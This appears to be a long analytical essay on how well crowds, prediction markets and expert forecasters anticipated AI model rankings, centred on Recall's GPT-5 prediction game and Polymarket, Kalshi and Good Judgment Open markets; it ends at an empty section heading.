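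The reply is a good one, but labs don't always meet their own standard. The AIME, the American mathematics competition in GPT-5's table, had only 30 questions in 2025. GPT-5 scored 94.6% and the smaller o4-mini 92.7%, a gap of little more than half a question. Even a precise measurement of a narrow skill doesn't show how much that skill matters elsewhere. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

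A community can also fix vagueness. Bean and colleagues recommend defining the ability first, choosing tasks that represent it, and reporting the uncertainty in the results. For delivering bad news, the definition could be that the reader learns the decision early, isn't left with false hope and doesn't feel blamed. The tasks could come from managers, doctors and teachers, in proportion to how often people have such conversations. Two people who have received that kind of news could grade each answer separately, and the organisers could publish how often they agreed. If they agreed only slightly more often than chance, the test wouldn't be ready to rank models.

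## Did the crowd know how good GPT-5 would be?

Recall reported that 65.9% of the 7.8 million forecasts were correct and concluded that people were "more right than wrong" about GPT-5. They expected it to win 72.4% of its contests, and it won 65.8%. Recall also gave figures for four of the eight skills it tested.

| Skill | Share of forecasts for GPT-5 | GPT-5's win rate | Accuracy Recall reported |
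|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 72.4% | 65.8% | 65.9% |
| Ethics | About 74% | Not given | 82.1% |
| Harm avoidance | About 73% | Not given | 79.3% |
| No em dashes | About 78% | Not given | 72.3% |
| Deception | 72% | 24.4% | Not given |

The three approximate shares are averages across the fifty opponents in Recall's snapshot of 6 August.

### What simple rules would have scored

Someone who chose GPT-5 every time would have been right in 65.8% of contests, the share it won. The crowd beat this base rate by 0.1 percentage points.

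Choosing GPT-5 every time was a sensible policy. It was the newest model from OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI ranked GPT-5 first of the 136 models it was tracking at the release. So the crowd did know something useful, that a leading lab's new flagship usually beats older models. But a forecaster could apply that rule without having heard of any of the fifty opponents.

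People chose GPT-5 in 72.4% of forecasts and its opponent in 27.6%. If those choices had been unrelated to which contests GPT-5 would win, people would have been right about 57% of the time. They would have correctly chosen GPT-5 in 47.6% of forecasts (0.724 × 0.658) and correctly chosen the opponent in 9.4% (0.276 × 0.342).

| Rule | All eight skills | Deception only |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose GPT-5 | 65.8% | 24.4% |
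| Always choose the opponent | 34.2% | 75.6% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Choose GPT-5 as often as the crowd did, but at random | 57% | 39% |

The snapshot shows that people can't have been nine points better than random at picking out the opponents that could beat GPT-5, even though comparing the crowd's 65.9% with the 57% suggests they were.

### What Recall probably measured

For 65.9% of forecasts to be correct, given how often the crowd chose GPT-5, people would have had to choose it about 79% of the time in contests it won and only 60% of the time in contests it lost. In Recall's snapshot, at least 66% of forecasts chose GPT-5 against every opponent on every skill. If the results had favoured the crowd as much as those shares allow, about 59% of the forecasts would have been correct.

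The ethics result is even harder to explain. GPT-5's largest share of the ethics forecasts was 77%, against a small model called Ministral 8B. So no more than 77% of people could have been right about any opponent, yet Recall reported 82.1% for the skill. Forecasts made after the snapshot could hardly account for the difference, because more than 95% of the later ethics forecasts would have had to be correct if ethics received its usual share. The 79.3% reported for harm avoidance also exceeds the largest share for that skill in the snapshot, 76.5%.

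The simplest explanation is that Recall scored the majority's choice in each pairing instead of each person's forecast. The majority chose GPT-5 in every pairing, so its accuracy would equal GPT-5's win rate, which is almost exactly 65.9%. Recall may have calculated accuracy another way, for example by leaving out some accounts, but its figures for ethics and harm avoidance can't be the share of all individual forecasts that were correct.

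If this explanation is right, "accuracy" on ethics reflects GPT-5's performance much more than the forecasters' skill. Winning 82.1% of contests would put GPT-5 in about tenth place among 51 models. Recall suggested that the crowd was better calibrated on ethics and safety than on technical skills, but GPT-5 may just have won more often on ethics and safety. The crowd's forecasts were also furthest off on deception, which is a safety matter.

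There is still a case for Recall's reading. Taking the majority's choice would have raised accuracy from at most 59% for individual forecasts to about 66%, which is the kind of improvement that combining many opinions is supposed to bring. Forecasts favoring GPT-5's opponents were scattered and cancelled out, leaving the sound judgment that GPT-5 was generally better. But the majority was wrong in about three quarters of the deception contests, and it never identified an opponent that would beat GPT-5 at anything.

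### Did people expect too much of GPT-5?

Nearly all of the gap between 72.4% and 65.8% comes from one skill, deception, although Recall described the gap as "systematic overestimation across domains". If each of the eight skills counts equally, people expected GPT-5 to win 72.5% of contests on the other seven, and it won 71.7%. If the reported accuracies are really win rates, people underestimated GPT-5 by about eight points on ethics and about six on harm avoidance.

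The deception gap depends partly on Recall's decision to count more deception as a win. If Recall had instead asked which model would be less deceptive, and people had chosen GPT-5 just as often, GPT-5 would have won 75.6% of those contests and 72.2% overall, almost exactly what the crowd expected.

Even so, a close match between 72.5% and 71.7% wouldn't show that people were well calibrated, because participants could only say whether GPT-5 would be stronger or weaker, not how likely that was. If a hundred people all think GPT-5 has a 70% chance of beating Grok 4 at persuasion, all hundred should choose GPT-5, giving it a 100% share. A share of 70% could mean that 70 people are certain it will win and 30 are certain it will lose, or that most of them are guessing.

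The yes-or-no format also leaves out how confident the forecaster is, which is the most useful part of a forecast. A well-informed person might give GPT-5 a 98% chance against Mistral Tiny and a 55% chance against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Predict records the same answer for both. Markets and expert forecasting sites collect odds or probabilities instead.

### The people who bet against GPT-5

Recall highlighted 45,576 people, 28.8% of participants, who bet against the majority on deception. They were right in 76.6% of those forecasts, and Recall asked whether they were lucky or had understood something.

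Someone who always bet against GPT-5 on this skill would have been right 75.6% of the time, one percentage point less than the forecasters. The forecasters' reasons made almost no difference to their score, since people who bet against GPT-5 because they disliked OpenAI, misread the question or clicked the wrong side by accident would also have been right about three quarters of the time.

With this many people, a one-point difference is probably too large to be chance if every forecast is treated as independent. But it may not reflect insight, because people didn't all face the same opponents. A group that happened to see slightly more of the models that beat GPT-5 would score slightly higher.

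Their forecasts on other skills would be more informative, because results on deception alone can't distinguish someone who reasoned about GPT-5's training from someone who bet against it on everything. Someone who expected OpenAI to train the model to be more careful about both hidden messages and harmful requests should have bet against it on deception and for it on harm avoidance. Someone who bet against GPT-5 on every skill would also have been right on deception, but only about a third of the time overall.

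### How many perfect records would luck produce?

According to Recall, 55,797 participants, or 35.3%, got every forecast right in at least one skill. Recall took this as a sign that some abilities follow more predictable rules than others.

Each person made about 49 forecasts on average, or about six per skill. Someone whose forecasts are each right 57% of the time has a 3.5% chance of getting all six right in a given skill. Across eight skills, the chance of at least one perfect record is about 24%. For someone who is right 65.8% of the time, the rate from always choosing GPT-5, that chance is 49%. Recall's 35.3% lies between the two.

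This estimate assumes that everyone made the same number of forecasts on each of eight skills, that all skills were equally easy, and that each forecast was right or wrong independently of the others. None of these assumptions is quite true, and the number of forecasts has by far the largest effect.

| Forecasts per skill | Chance of a perfect skill if 57% are right | Chance if 65.8% are right |
|---|---|---|
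| 2 | 96% | 99% |
| 4 | 59% | 81% |
| 6 | 24% | 49% |
| 8 | 9% | 25% |
| 10 | 3% | 12% |

People almost certainly spread their forecasts unevenly. One commenter on Product Hunt, for example, mentioned making predictions about image creation, code generation and persuasiveness, three of the nine skills. If half the participants made two forecasts per skill and half made ten, the average would still be six, but about 49% of people who were right 57% of the time would have a perfect record on at least one skill. Unless Recall set a minimum, someone who made only one forecast on a skill and got it right would also have a perfect record.

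A person can also get a perfect record without any skill at forecasting, because GPT-5 was more likely to win on some skills than on others. If GPT-5 won 82.1% of its ethics contests, a person who picked it in six of them would have had a 31% chance of being right every time. On deception, the chance would have been about one in 5,000.

The 35.3% may also be slightly too low as a share of forecasters. Recall's results page calls the 158,175 people "registered users" and then refers to "those who made predictions", which suggests that some made none. The page's title gives a total of 159,973 users, but the difference of 1,798 is too small to affect the main results.

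### What people thought of the fifty opponents

In Recall's snapshot, people gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only a slightly better chance against GPT-5 than they gave Mistral Tiny. Across all skills, 31.4% of forecasts favoured Gemini, the highest share for any model, and 23.9% favoured Mistral Tiny. Mistral Large had the lowest share, 23.6%, just below Mistral Tiny. If people had known much about the models, they would have given Gemini a far better chance than Mistral Tiny.

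| Opponent | Share of forecasts that it would beat GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% |
| Grok 4 | 29.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.3% |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 26.9% |
| o3 Pro | 26.9% |
| Llemma 7b | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25.1% |
| A 7B model for Solidity code | 24.2% |
| Mistral Tiny | 23.9% |
| Mistral Large | 23.6% |

The top of the list is reasonable, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were among GPT-5's strongest rivals. They scored 145 and 147 on Epoch AI's index, where GPT-5 scored 150. But OpenAI's o3 Pro also scored 147, and people gave it the same chance as Gemma 3n 4B, a small model that Google designed to run on phones. Gemma also ranked above Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

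These differences are too large to be sampling error. Opponents received an average of about 113,000 forecasts each, which would give a margin of error of about a quarter of a percentage point if the forecasts were independent. People did favour Gemma over Opus, but probably not because of anything they knew about the two models.

Brand recognition explains the order better. The five opponents with the highest shares came from Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and Alibaba, all of which had been in the news. Someone who knew Google but had never heard of "Opus" might well have given Gemma the better chance. Brand recognition would also explain why Claude Sonnet 4 finished three points above the larger Opus 4, if more people had used Sonnet.

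Opponents with famous names also seem to have attracted more forecasts. The plain average of the fifty shares is 25.7%, but opponents received 26.9% of all forecasts in the snapshot. Leaving out the em dash skill, where opponents had unusually low shares, would raise the plain average only to about 26%, so opponents with high shares must have appeared more often or been skipped less.

The high shares at the bottom are harder to explain. Nearly a quarter of forecasts on code generation favoured Mistral Tiny, and a quarter of those on empathy favoured the Solidity model. Few people who recognised these models could have believed they would win.

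Careless clicking would produce this pattern. Suppose 48% of forecasts were coin tosses and the rest chose GPT-5. Every opponent would then receive 24%, close to the lowest shares in the snapshot. Honest guesses would have the same effect, since people who had never heard of Llemma couldn't judge it, and Predict's two choices gave them no good way to say so. The snapshot doesn't show how many forecasts were careless clicks, how many were honest guesses, or how many came from people who liked to back the underdog.

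The shares also varied by skill, so at least some forecasters read the questions. Gemini received 33.8% of forecasts on harm avoidance but only 23.2% on em dashes. Forecasters favoured GPT-5 by the widest margin on em dashes, perhaps because they expected OpenAI to fix a habit that many users had complained about. This agreement among forecasters may be why Recall called em dashes its "most predictable" skill, although it reported higher accuracy on ethics.

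### Rewards and duplicate accounts

Participants had a reason to make forecasts even if they had no opinion. Recall offered rewards for taking part in Predict, and it already had a points programme called Surge. Dataliquidity's *Recall Surge* describes how people earned points, called fragments, by completing tasks that helped the project. Anyone who referred a friend received a bonus equal to 10% of the friend's lifetime points.

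The points later had financial value. In October 2025, a month after the comparison with GPT-5's results, Recall announced an airdrop, a free distribution of its crypto token. The top 250,000 human users on the points leaderboard qualified for a share. Recall said this group had shown "sustained participation" in voting and other activities that earned points, but didn't mention accuracy.

If careful and careless forecasts earn the same points, people can earn them fastest by clicking without thinking. Some comments under the launch post on Product Hunt, such as "vote done", read like reports of a finished chore. But Recall had told participants it wanted to find people with good judgment, so they may have expected accuracy to count eventually, which would have given them some reason to try.

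Rewards also encourage people to open several accounts. Fuul's *How Recall transformed its community from points to long term stakers* reports that more than 900,000 participants had earned points from Recall and that a significant portion of the activity probably came from bots. Checks before the airdrop removed more than 300,000 duplicate accounts. Fuul supplied the software that distributed the tokens and was advertising its service, so it had some reason to overstate the problem.

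Recall says its partner Human Passport checked for groups of accounts that collected the same badges in the same order, acted at the same times or received money from the same source. It says Human Passport removed the clear cases and asked users in unclear cases for more proof that they were real people.

These figures cover all of Recall's activities, so they don't show how many of Predict's participants were duplicates. If the proportion were the same, at least 50,000 of its 158,175 accounts would be duplicates. The actual number could be far lower, because the game was short, or higher, because clicking through pairs of models is easy to automate. In its September post on the forecasts, Recall doesn't mention filtering out duplicates.

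Duplicates could shift the results in different directions. A program that clicked at random would move every share towards 50%, and one that always chose GPT-5 would raise GPT-5's share. In both cases the crowd would contain fewer independent opinions than its size suggests. If one person controlled a hundred accounts, that person's mistakes would be repeated across all of them and wouldn't cancel out.

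### Forecasts made after the snapshot

About 2.15 million forecasts, or 28% of the total, came after the 6 August snapshot. OpenAI released GPT-5 the next day, so some of these forecasters may have been able to try the model before forecasting.

Recall wrote in its post that people made their forecasts before OpenAI released GPT-5, but on its results page that they made them before GPT-5's results were public. By the second account, people could have made forecasts as late as 28 August, when Recall published its test report. That would have given them three weeks after the release to ask GPT-5 for a letter without em dashes and count the dashes before forecasting.

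The pace of the game suggests that many of the late forecasts could still have been genuine. Predict gathered its first 5.65 million forecasts in about four days, about 1.4 million a day. At that rate the rest would have taken a day and a half, so most could have arrived before the release or within hours of it. But a Four Pillars article dated 27 August gave a total of only 5.88 million, from more than 110,000 people. If that number was current, nearly two million forecasts came three weeks after the release. It seems more likely that the article used a figure from early August.

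People who forecast after the snapshot don't seem to have behaved much differently. They chose GPT-5 about 71% of the time, compared with 73.1% before, assuming both totals cover the same skills. This small drop could mean that some forecasters had tried GPT-5 and found it disappointing, but a different mix of opponents could explain it just as well.

### Which data could settle the question

More forecasts of the same kind wouldn't help much, because the game tested only one new model on eight skills. The fifty results within a skill are closely related, since they all depend on how well GPT-5 did. If GPT-5 is poor at hiding messages, for example, it will lose to most of the fifty other models. The 7.8 million forecasts were therefore largely about eight facts, and a crowd could easily be right or wrong about several of those by luck.

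The forecast dataset and skill leaderboards that Recall linked to in September should make it possible to test whether people knew which opponents would beat GPT-5. For each skill, the test would compare the share of forecasts favoring opponents that beat GPT-5 with the share favoring opponents that lost to it. If people knew something about the models, the first share should be clearly higher. The test would be most useful among the strongest opponents, where knowing that GPT-5 is new isn't enough to predict the winner.

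Testing Hill's bet that some people have better intuition requires each person's record. One could find the most accurate tenth of forecasters on four of the skills and see how they did on the other four. If they had only been lucky, they would do no better on those than people who chose GPT-5 equally often. It would be best to put deception and ethics in different halves, because GPT-5 did badly at one and probably well at the other, so always choosing the same side would not work in both.

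The time of each forecast would show how many people made theirs before the release, and the list of accounts that Human Passport removed would show how much the duplicates mattered. If the dataset contains only totals for each model and skill, outsiders can run the first test, but only Recall could have run the others.

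## Do markets and experts forecast model rankings better?

Recall's players answered yes or no and earned rewards for taking part. Traders on a betting market lose money when they are wrong, and the market price serves as a probability. Polymarket, a cryptocurrency betting site, regularly opens markets where traders bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a month.

Each company has its own contract. A "yes" share pays $1 if that company comes first and nothing otherwise, so someone who buys at 70 cents breaks even on average if the company has a 70% chance of winning. A trader who thinks the chance is 80% expects to make 10 cents on each share, and buying pushes the price up. A trader who thinks it is 60% can buy "no" shares for about 30 cents, which pushes the price down. People therefore read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance.

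### "Best" and "top"

A market needs an exact definition of "best" to pay out. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June?*, a page of trading data, includes the rule for June 2026. The winner was the company with the highest-ranked model on Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 30 June, with style control off. If two models tied on rank, the higher unrounded Arena score would decide, and if those scores were also equal, the company whose name came first alphabetically would win.

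A second market, Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has top AI model end of June?*, used the same leaderboard, hour and tie-breaks, but with style control on, which corrects the scores for length and formatting. Apart from a bracketed note about style control, the two markets' titles differ by one word, "best" in the first and "top" in the second.

The two markets can have different winners even though they use the same votes. Suppose company A's wordy model has 1500 points without the correction and company B's terser model has 1495. If the correction takes 12 points from A and 3 from B, B leads 1492 to 1488. The "best" market then pays A's backers, and the "top" market pays B's.

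| Market or contract | Style control | Volume | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, all companies | Off | $7.5 million | Not given |
| September 2025, all companies | On | $302,000 | Not given |
| November 2025, xAI only | Off | $514,000 | 1,302 |
| December 2025, OpenAI only | On | $139,000 | 676 |
| June 2026, all companies, by 20 May | Off | $5 million | 7,380 |
| June 2026, all companies, by 13 May | On | $1 million | 1,747 |

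In June 2026 most of the money was on the ranking without style control, although Arena had made style control the default for ordinary chat the year before. Traders may simply have preferred the busier market, where it is easier to buy and sell.

A market can have a large trading volume without many informed traders. For example, Polymarket Explorer lists late trades on xAI's contract for November 2025 that provide little evidence about xAI's models. "Yes" shares then cost a tenth of a cent, and one trader paid $35 for 35,000 of them, which would have paid out $35,000. Another trader paid about $1,998 for 2,000 "no" shares to make $2.

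A contract can also trade near $1 when the difference in quality is very small. In the ranking for 16–22 November 2026 that IT之家 reported, Google had the top three models, so their order didn't affect a bet on the company. The best model from another company, Meta's Muse Wonder, had 1511 points, 16 fewer than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. With that gap, a trader could be fairly sure of Google if no new model appeared, even though Carbon should win only about 52% of its battles against Muse Wonder.

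### A market on a coding test

Kalshi, a rival exchange, has a market that pays out on the company with the highest coding average on LiveBench, which is a benchmark and doesn't depend on votes. LiveBench periodically rewrites its questions so that models can't rely on memorised answers. The market's deadline is 10 a.m. Eastern Time on 31 December 2026. According to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), Claude Fable 5 led in late August with 85.99 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 83.94.

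Traders were offering almost 60 cents for Anthropic's contract, but an eight-member panel, which the article describes as expert, gave Anthropic a median chance of only 35.0% and OpenAI 36.7%. Seven of the eight thought the most likely upset was a Codex-branded version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which didn't exist yet. Anyone who trusted the panel could have bought "no" shares for a little over 40 cents and expected them to be worth 65 cents.

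The panel also gave companies without a contract a 9.5% chance of winning. One of them, Abacus.AI, was fifth. If such a company wins, all nine contracts expire worthless, so their "yes" prices should add up to less than $1.

Polymarket's prices were very different in mid-October. 商傳媒 reported that traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model at the end of the month, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5% and OpenAI less than 1%. The panel narrowly favoured OpenAI for coding at the end of the year. Both forecasts could be sensible, because the panel was predicting results on a coding test, while Polymarket's traders, if it used its usual rule, were predicting votes on ordinary chat.

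### How often have they been right?

Good Judgment Open asks forecasters for probabilities but takes no bets. It grades them with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better. Someone who believes the chance is 70% and says so should expect a score of 0.21. Claiming certainty would raise the expected score to 0.30, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe.

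On Roche's question about who would lead Arena's text ranking on 30 September 2025, the final crowd forecast was 84% for Google, 10% for OpenAI and 4% for Anthropic. Google won. Good Judgment Open counted 431 forecasts from 128 people.

Polymarket had a market on almost the same event, except that it was set five hours earlier and had style control on. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?*, another page of trading data, shows Google's contract rising by 0.9 cents to settle at $1, so traders had most likely put the chance at about 99%. The market was closer to the truth, but by then anyone could look up who was leading. The crowd's 84% is surprisingly low for the day before, but some of the forecasts may have been out of date, since people made only three or four each in nearly four months.

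The rule "whoever leads now will still lead" would also have been right. Google was first when Roche's question was drafted in May. It was still first on 30 September, 7 points ahead of Anthropic, when the site prepared its next question. Good Judgment Open's *Will a Google large language model (LLM) be ranked first* (2025) covered the ranking on 12 December. The crowd's forecast for yes rose almost 22 points in a month to 96%, probably because Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November.

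The crowd didn't always follow that rule. In February 2026, Roche asked who would lead on 29 May. Google was then 12 points ahead of xAI, but early forecasters on Good Judgment Open favoured Anthropic, giving it 34%, against 29.5% for Google and 22% for xAI. Around the end of May, Polymarket's traders gave Anthropic an 84% to 89% chance of leading at the end of June, so the early forecasters seem to have been right to doubt that Google would stay ahead.

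Polymarket's August 2025 market compares most directly with Recall's game. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* gives the market's rule. It paid out on the 31st, a little over three weeks after GPT-5's release, and Google won. Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* lists traders who had bought OpenAI at prices from 16 to 52 cents. One had paid nearly $700 for about 1,342 shares at 52 cents, which became worthless. In Recall's game, more than two thirds of forecasts were for GPT-5 over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Recall's players were predicting individual skills, while the market was decided by uncorrected votes on everything.

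A few correct forecasts can't show whether prices are calibrated, meaning that events priced at 70% happen about 70% of the time. It takes about 80 independent questions to distinguish a true rate of 70% from one of 60% with reasonable confidence. At one question a month, that would take almost seven years.

The nearest thing to a calibration study is an analysis of Polymarket and Kalshi markets on many subjects, published in the magazine Asterisk (2026). It is by the head of FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting and so competes with such markets. He started with about 194,000 markets from January 2024 to March 2026 and kept 6,797 that seemed potentially useful. Markets with more trading were more accurate if they lasted at least 90 days, which only about a quarter did. He found no significant relationship between trading volume and accuracy in shorter markets. Most markets on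 the month's best model are short, so their millions of dollars in volume aren't good evidence of accuracy.

He didn't measure the calibration of AI markets separately. He counted dozens of them, with $25 million bet on which labs would have the top models, and judged them too poor to help anyone choose a supplier. One of his reasons was that Arena's votes are not a credible measure of the best model. This is an objection to the question being bet on, since a market could predict Arena's ranking perfectly and still be useless to a hospital choosing a model.

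### A survey on benchmark scores

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people in a survey to forecast the best scores any model would reach by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the 421 forecasters came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Of these, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. They were expert by the standards of a public game, but they also expected AI to advance quickly.

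| Benchmark | Best score, counting OpenAI's o3 | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% ranges that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
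| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

A forecast of no change in scores would have been far less accurate than the forecasters on four of the five benchmarks. On SWE-bench it would have been only slightly less accurate, at 9 points too low compared with the forecasters' 7 points too high.

The last column covers people who also gave a range they were 80% sure would contain the result, and shows the percentage whose range did. If they were well calibrated, this should be about 80%. The average over the five benchmarks is 81%, which is very good, though everyone was forecasting the same five results. Epoch AI revised the OSWorld result upwards after publication, and may have calculated that row's percentage from the old figure.

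The near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath partly reflects two errors that cancelled out. OpenAI announced o3's results while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.

The same people forecast less accurately outside benchmarks. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 57.7% of their ranges included the actual figure.

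None of this shows that they could have picked the leading company. Forecasters can predict a benchmark record by extending the trend, without knowing which lab will set it. A ranking, however, depends on the small gaps between labs and on which of them release a model before the deadline.

### Bets by people who already know

Prices in these markets depend heavily on release dates. Meta's price for October 2026 rose from about 1.5% to 3.5% after the company launched Muse Wonder. In mid-2026, traders overwhelmingly backed Anthropic to lead that year, according to OnlineCasinoReports' *Prediction Markets Back Anthropic to Keep the AI Crown in 2026*. By October, they favoured Google for the month. Traders also bet directly on release dates. A market on whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 by 10 August 2025 had $3 million in volume and 1,481 traders, according to Polymarket Explorer.

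A lab's employees know its release dates before the public does. They may also know how testers responded to a model, because Arena tests unreleased models for developers and shares some of the feedback. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them. The Information reported suspicions that such traders had inside knowledge, perhaps because they worked at the companies. The pattern doesn't prove this, because rumours often precede a release and people look harder at accounts that won than at accounts that guessed and lost.

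Stronger evidence followed in February 2026, when WIRED reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*). OpenAI did not identify the employee or the trades. Particle.news' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Use of Confidential Data on Prediction Markets* cites the data firm Unusual Whales, which had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts around OpenAI events since 2023. Thirteen of those accounts were new and had staked $309,486 before OpenAI launched its ChatGPT browser. In June 2026, US authorities charged a Google employee who had won more than $1 million on Polymarket, allegedly with the help of company data (Hively, 2026, *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets*).

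Labs and other technology companies have responded by extending their rules on share trading to prediction markets. Exchanges can also punish traders directly. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Kalshi suspended a video editor for two years and fined him $20,000 after he traded about $4,000, with near-perfect success, on markets about his employer, the YouTube star MrBeast. Kalshi also alerted federal authorities. An exchange could do the same to someone who bets on an employer's next AI model, though this case did not involve AI.

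Prediction markets have courted insiders as a source of "signal", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Suppose a contract on a release by Saturday trades at 40 cents, and an employee who knows the launch is on Thursday buys until the price reaches 90. Everyone who looks at the price now has a better forecast. Other traders may copy the bet and move the price faster. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), a study of 78,496 longshot bets on Polymarket, raises this possibility, mainly out of concern about what military insiders could reveal.

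That better forecast comes at the expense of the people who sold to the employee. They lose between 10 and 60 cents a share, even if 40% was the best estimate possible from public information. If this happens often, sensible outsiders will stop trading, and the market will lose their knowledge about questions no insider can answer, such as whether voters will like a model once they can use it. An employee who plans to bet also has a reason to keep the news quiet until after buying the shares.

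For AI releases, the gain in accuracy hardly seems worth that cost. The suspicious bets on GPT-5.2 came within about a week of the launch, and few people outside the market could have made much use of a few days' notice. A rival lab might have benefited most.

### Expecting one success to predict another

Most people decide what to use a model for by trying it on something and guessing what else it can do, not by consulting a market. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people make that guess.

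Vafa and colleagues showed paid participants a question and asked how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then showed participants how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, in subjects from law to arithmetic. Most random pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate, since people learn little about a model's addition from its right answer about a television comedy. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used those pairs more often. They collected 18,972 examples.

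The small model predicted people's reactions fairly well. Given one new pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, it ranked the first higher about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

Vafa and colleagues then compared these expectations with the real answers of eight models. Each forecast earned credit according to

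credit = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that it will. The number α sets how much a wrong answer counts relative to a right one, and at 1 they count equally. With α at 99, the credit fits someone who would use the model only when at least 99% sure it will answer correctly, perhaps for medical advice.

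When mistakes carried a small penalty, GPT-4 ranked first with a score of 0.569 out of 1, and the small model Alpaca ranked last with 0.466. At the 99% setting, where mistakes counted more, the order reversed, with Alpaca scoring 0.392 and GPT-4 0.379. People had seen the larger model answer some questions correctly and trusted it on others that it got wrong. For instance, Llama-2 70B kept track of which football player was in which position in one puzzle but failed on another with nearly the same wording.

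The reversal reflects a difference of only a point or two in people's average confidence. At the 99% setting, nearly all the credit comes from questions the model got wrong, so the scores mean that average confidence on those questions was a little over 60% for both models. The scores fall fairly steadily from the smaller models to the larger ones, but they come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the small trained model supplied the beliefs. The participants judged an unnamed model, so they couldn't use what they knew about GPT-4. Vafa and colleagues expected such beliefs to change as people learned more about language models, and both the models and their users have changed a great deal since 2024.

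Still, the mechanism can make a better model do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do advanced calculus but not basic calculus. Someone who sees the second model solve an advanced problem will reasonably give it basic ones too and get wrong answers, while someone using the first model would never have given it calculus problems.

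### Compared with Recall's crowd

| Forecasters | What they predict | How they answer | What they gain if they are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall Predict | Whether GPT-5 beats one opponent at one skill | Stronger or weaker | Unclear, since Recall rewarded taking part |
| Polymarket | Which company leads Arena at a set hour | By buying at a price | Money |
| Kalshi's LiveBench market | Which company leads a coding test | By buying at a price | Money |
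| Good Judgment Open | Which company leads Arena | A probability for each company | A better accuracy score |
| AI Digest's survey | The best score on each benchmark | A number, with an optional range | A higher place on the survey's leaderboard |

The markets and Good Judgment Open give forecasters better incentives than Recall did, and their forecasts contain more information. A trader who knows nothing about Mistral Tiny can skip it, whereas a random click on Recall still counted as a forecast. But the markets and Good Judgment Open have too short a record on AI rankings to show that they predict much better than the current leaderboard does, and Recall's crowd barely beat a simple rule.

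Recall's players also had a harder task than traders predicting which company will lead Arena. Knowing the current scores, release schedules and settlement rule helps those traders, and they can do well without any view of what the models are good at. Predicting whether GPT-5 will hide a message or write a kind rejection letter requires thinking about how the model behaves. Most of Recall's players seem not to have done this, since they backed GPT-5 about as strongly on deception, where it usually lost, as on everything else.

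Asking players for probabilities would have shown this. A player who gave GPT-5 a 72% chance in every deception contest would have had an average Brier score of about 0.41, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

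## Whose preferences does a ranking represent?

A ranking made from votes depends on who cast them, because each vote records only which answer one person liked better. There is no later result to check a vote against, as there is for a forecast.

### What is known about Arena's voters

LMArena publishes almost nothing about the people who vote. Its FAQ describes them as "a diverse global community" that includes students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but gives no numbers. The company may know more than it publishes. Its *Privacy Policy* lists prompts and votes among the data it collects, along with metadata that can include location, though location alone wouldn't reveal a voter's age, education or job.

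The released votes contain even less information about voters. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, found only one clue to a voter's group, the language of the prompt. This clue is weak because it doesn't distinguish a Polish engineer who writes in English from a pensioner in Ohio.

Even so, voters in different languages sometimes prefer different models. Khalaf and colleagues found that, on the five pairs of models that divided the language groups most, two groups picked at random disagreed about the better model 42% to 47% of the time. For example, non-English groups favoured the small Gemini 2.0 Flash much more than Claude Opus 4 with extended thinking, the stronger model overall. But these are the most extreme of many pairs, and some would look divided by chance.

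In its launch post for HUMAINE on Hugging Face, Prolific suggests that open sites attract too many tech-savvy users. This is plausible, since about a quarter of Arena's prompts in mid-2025 were about code, compared with 4.2% of the messages in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT. Arena overcounted code at the time, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

### SEAL Showdown's users

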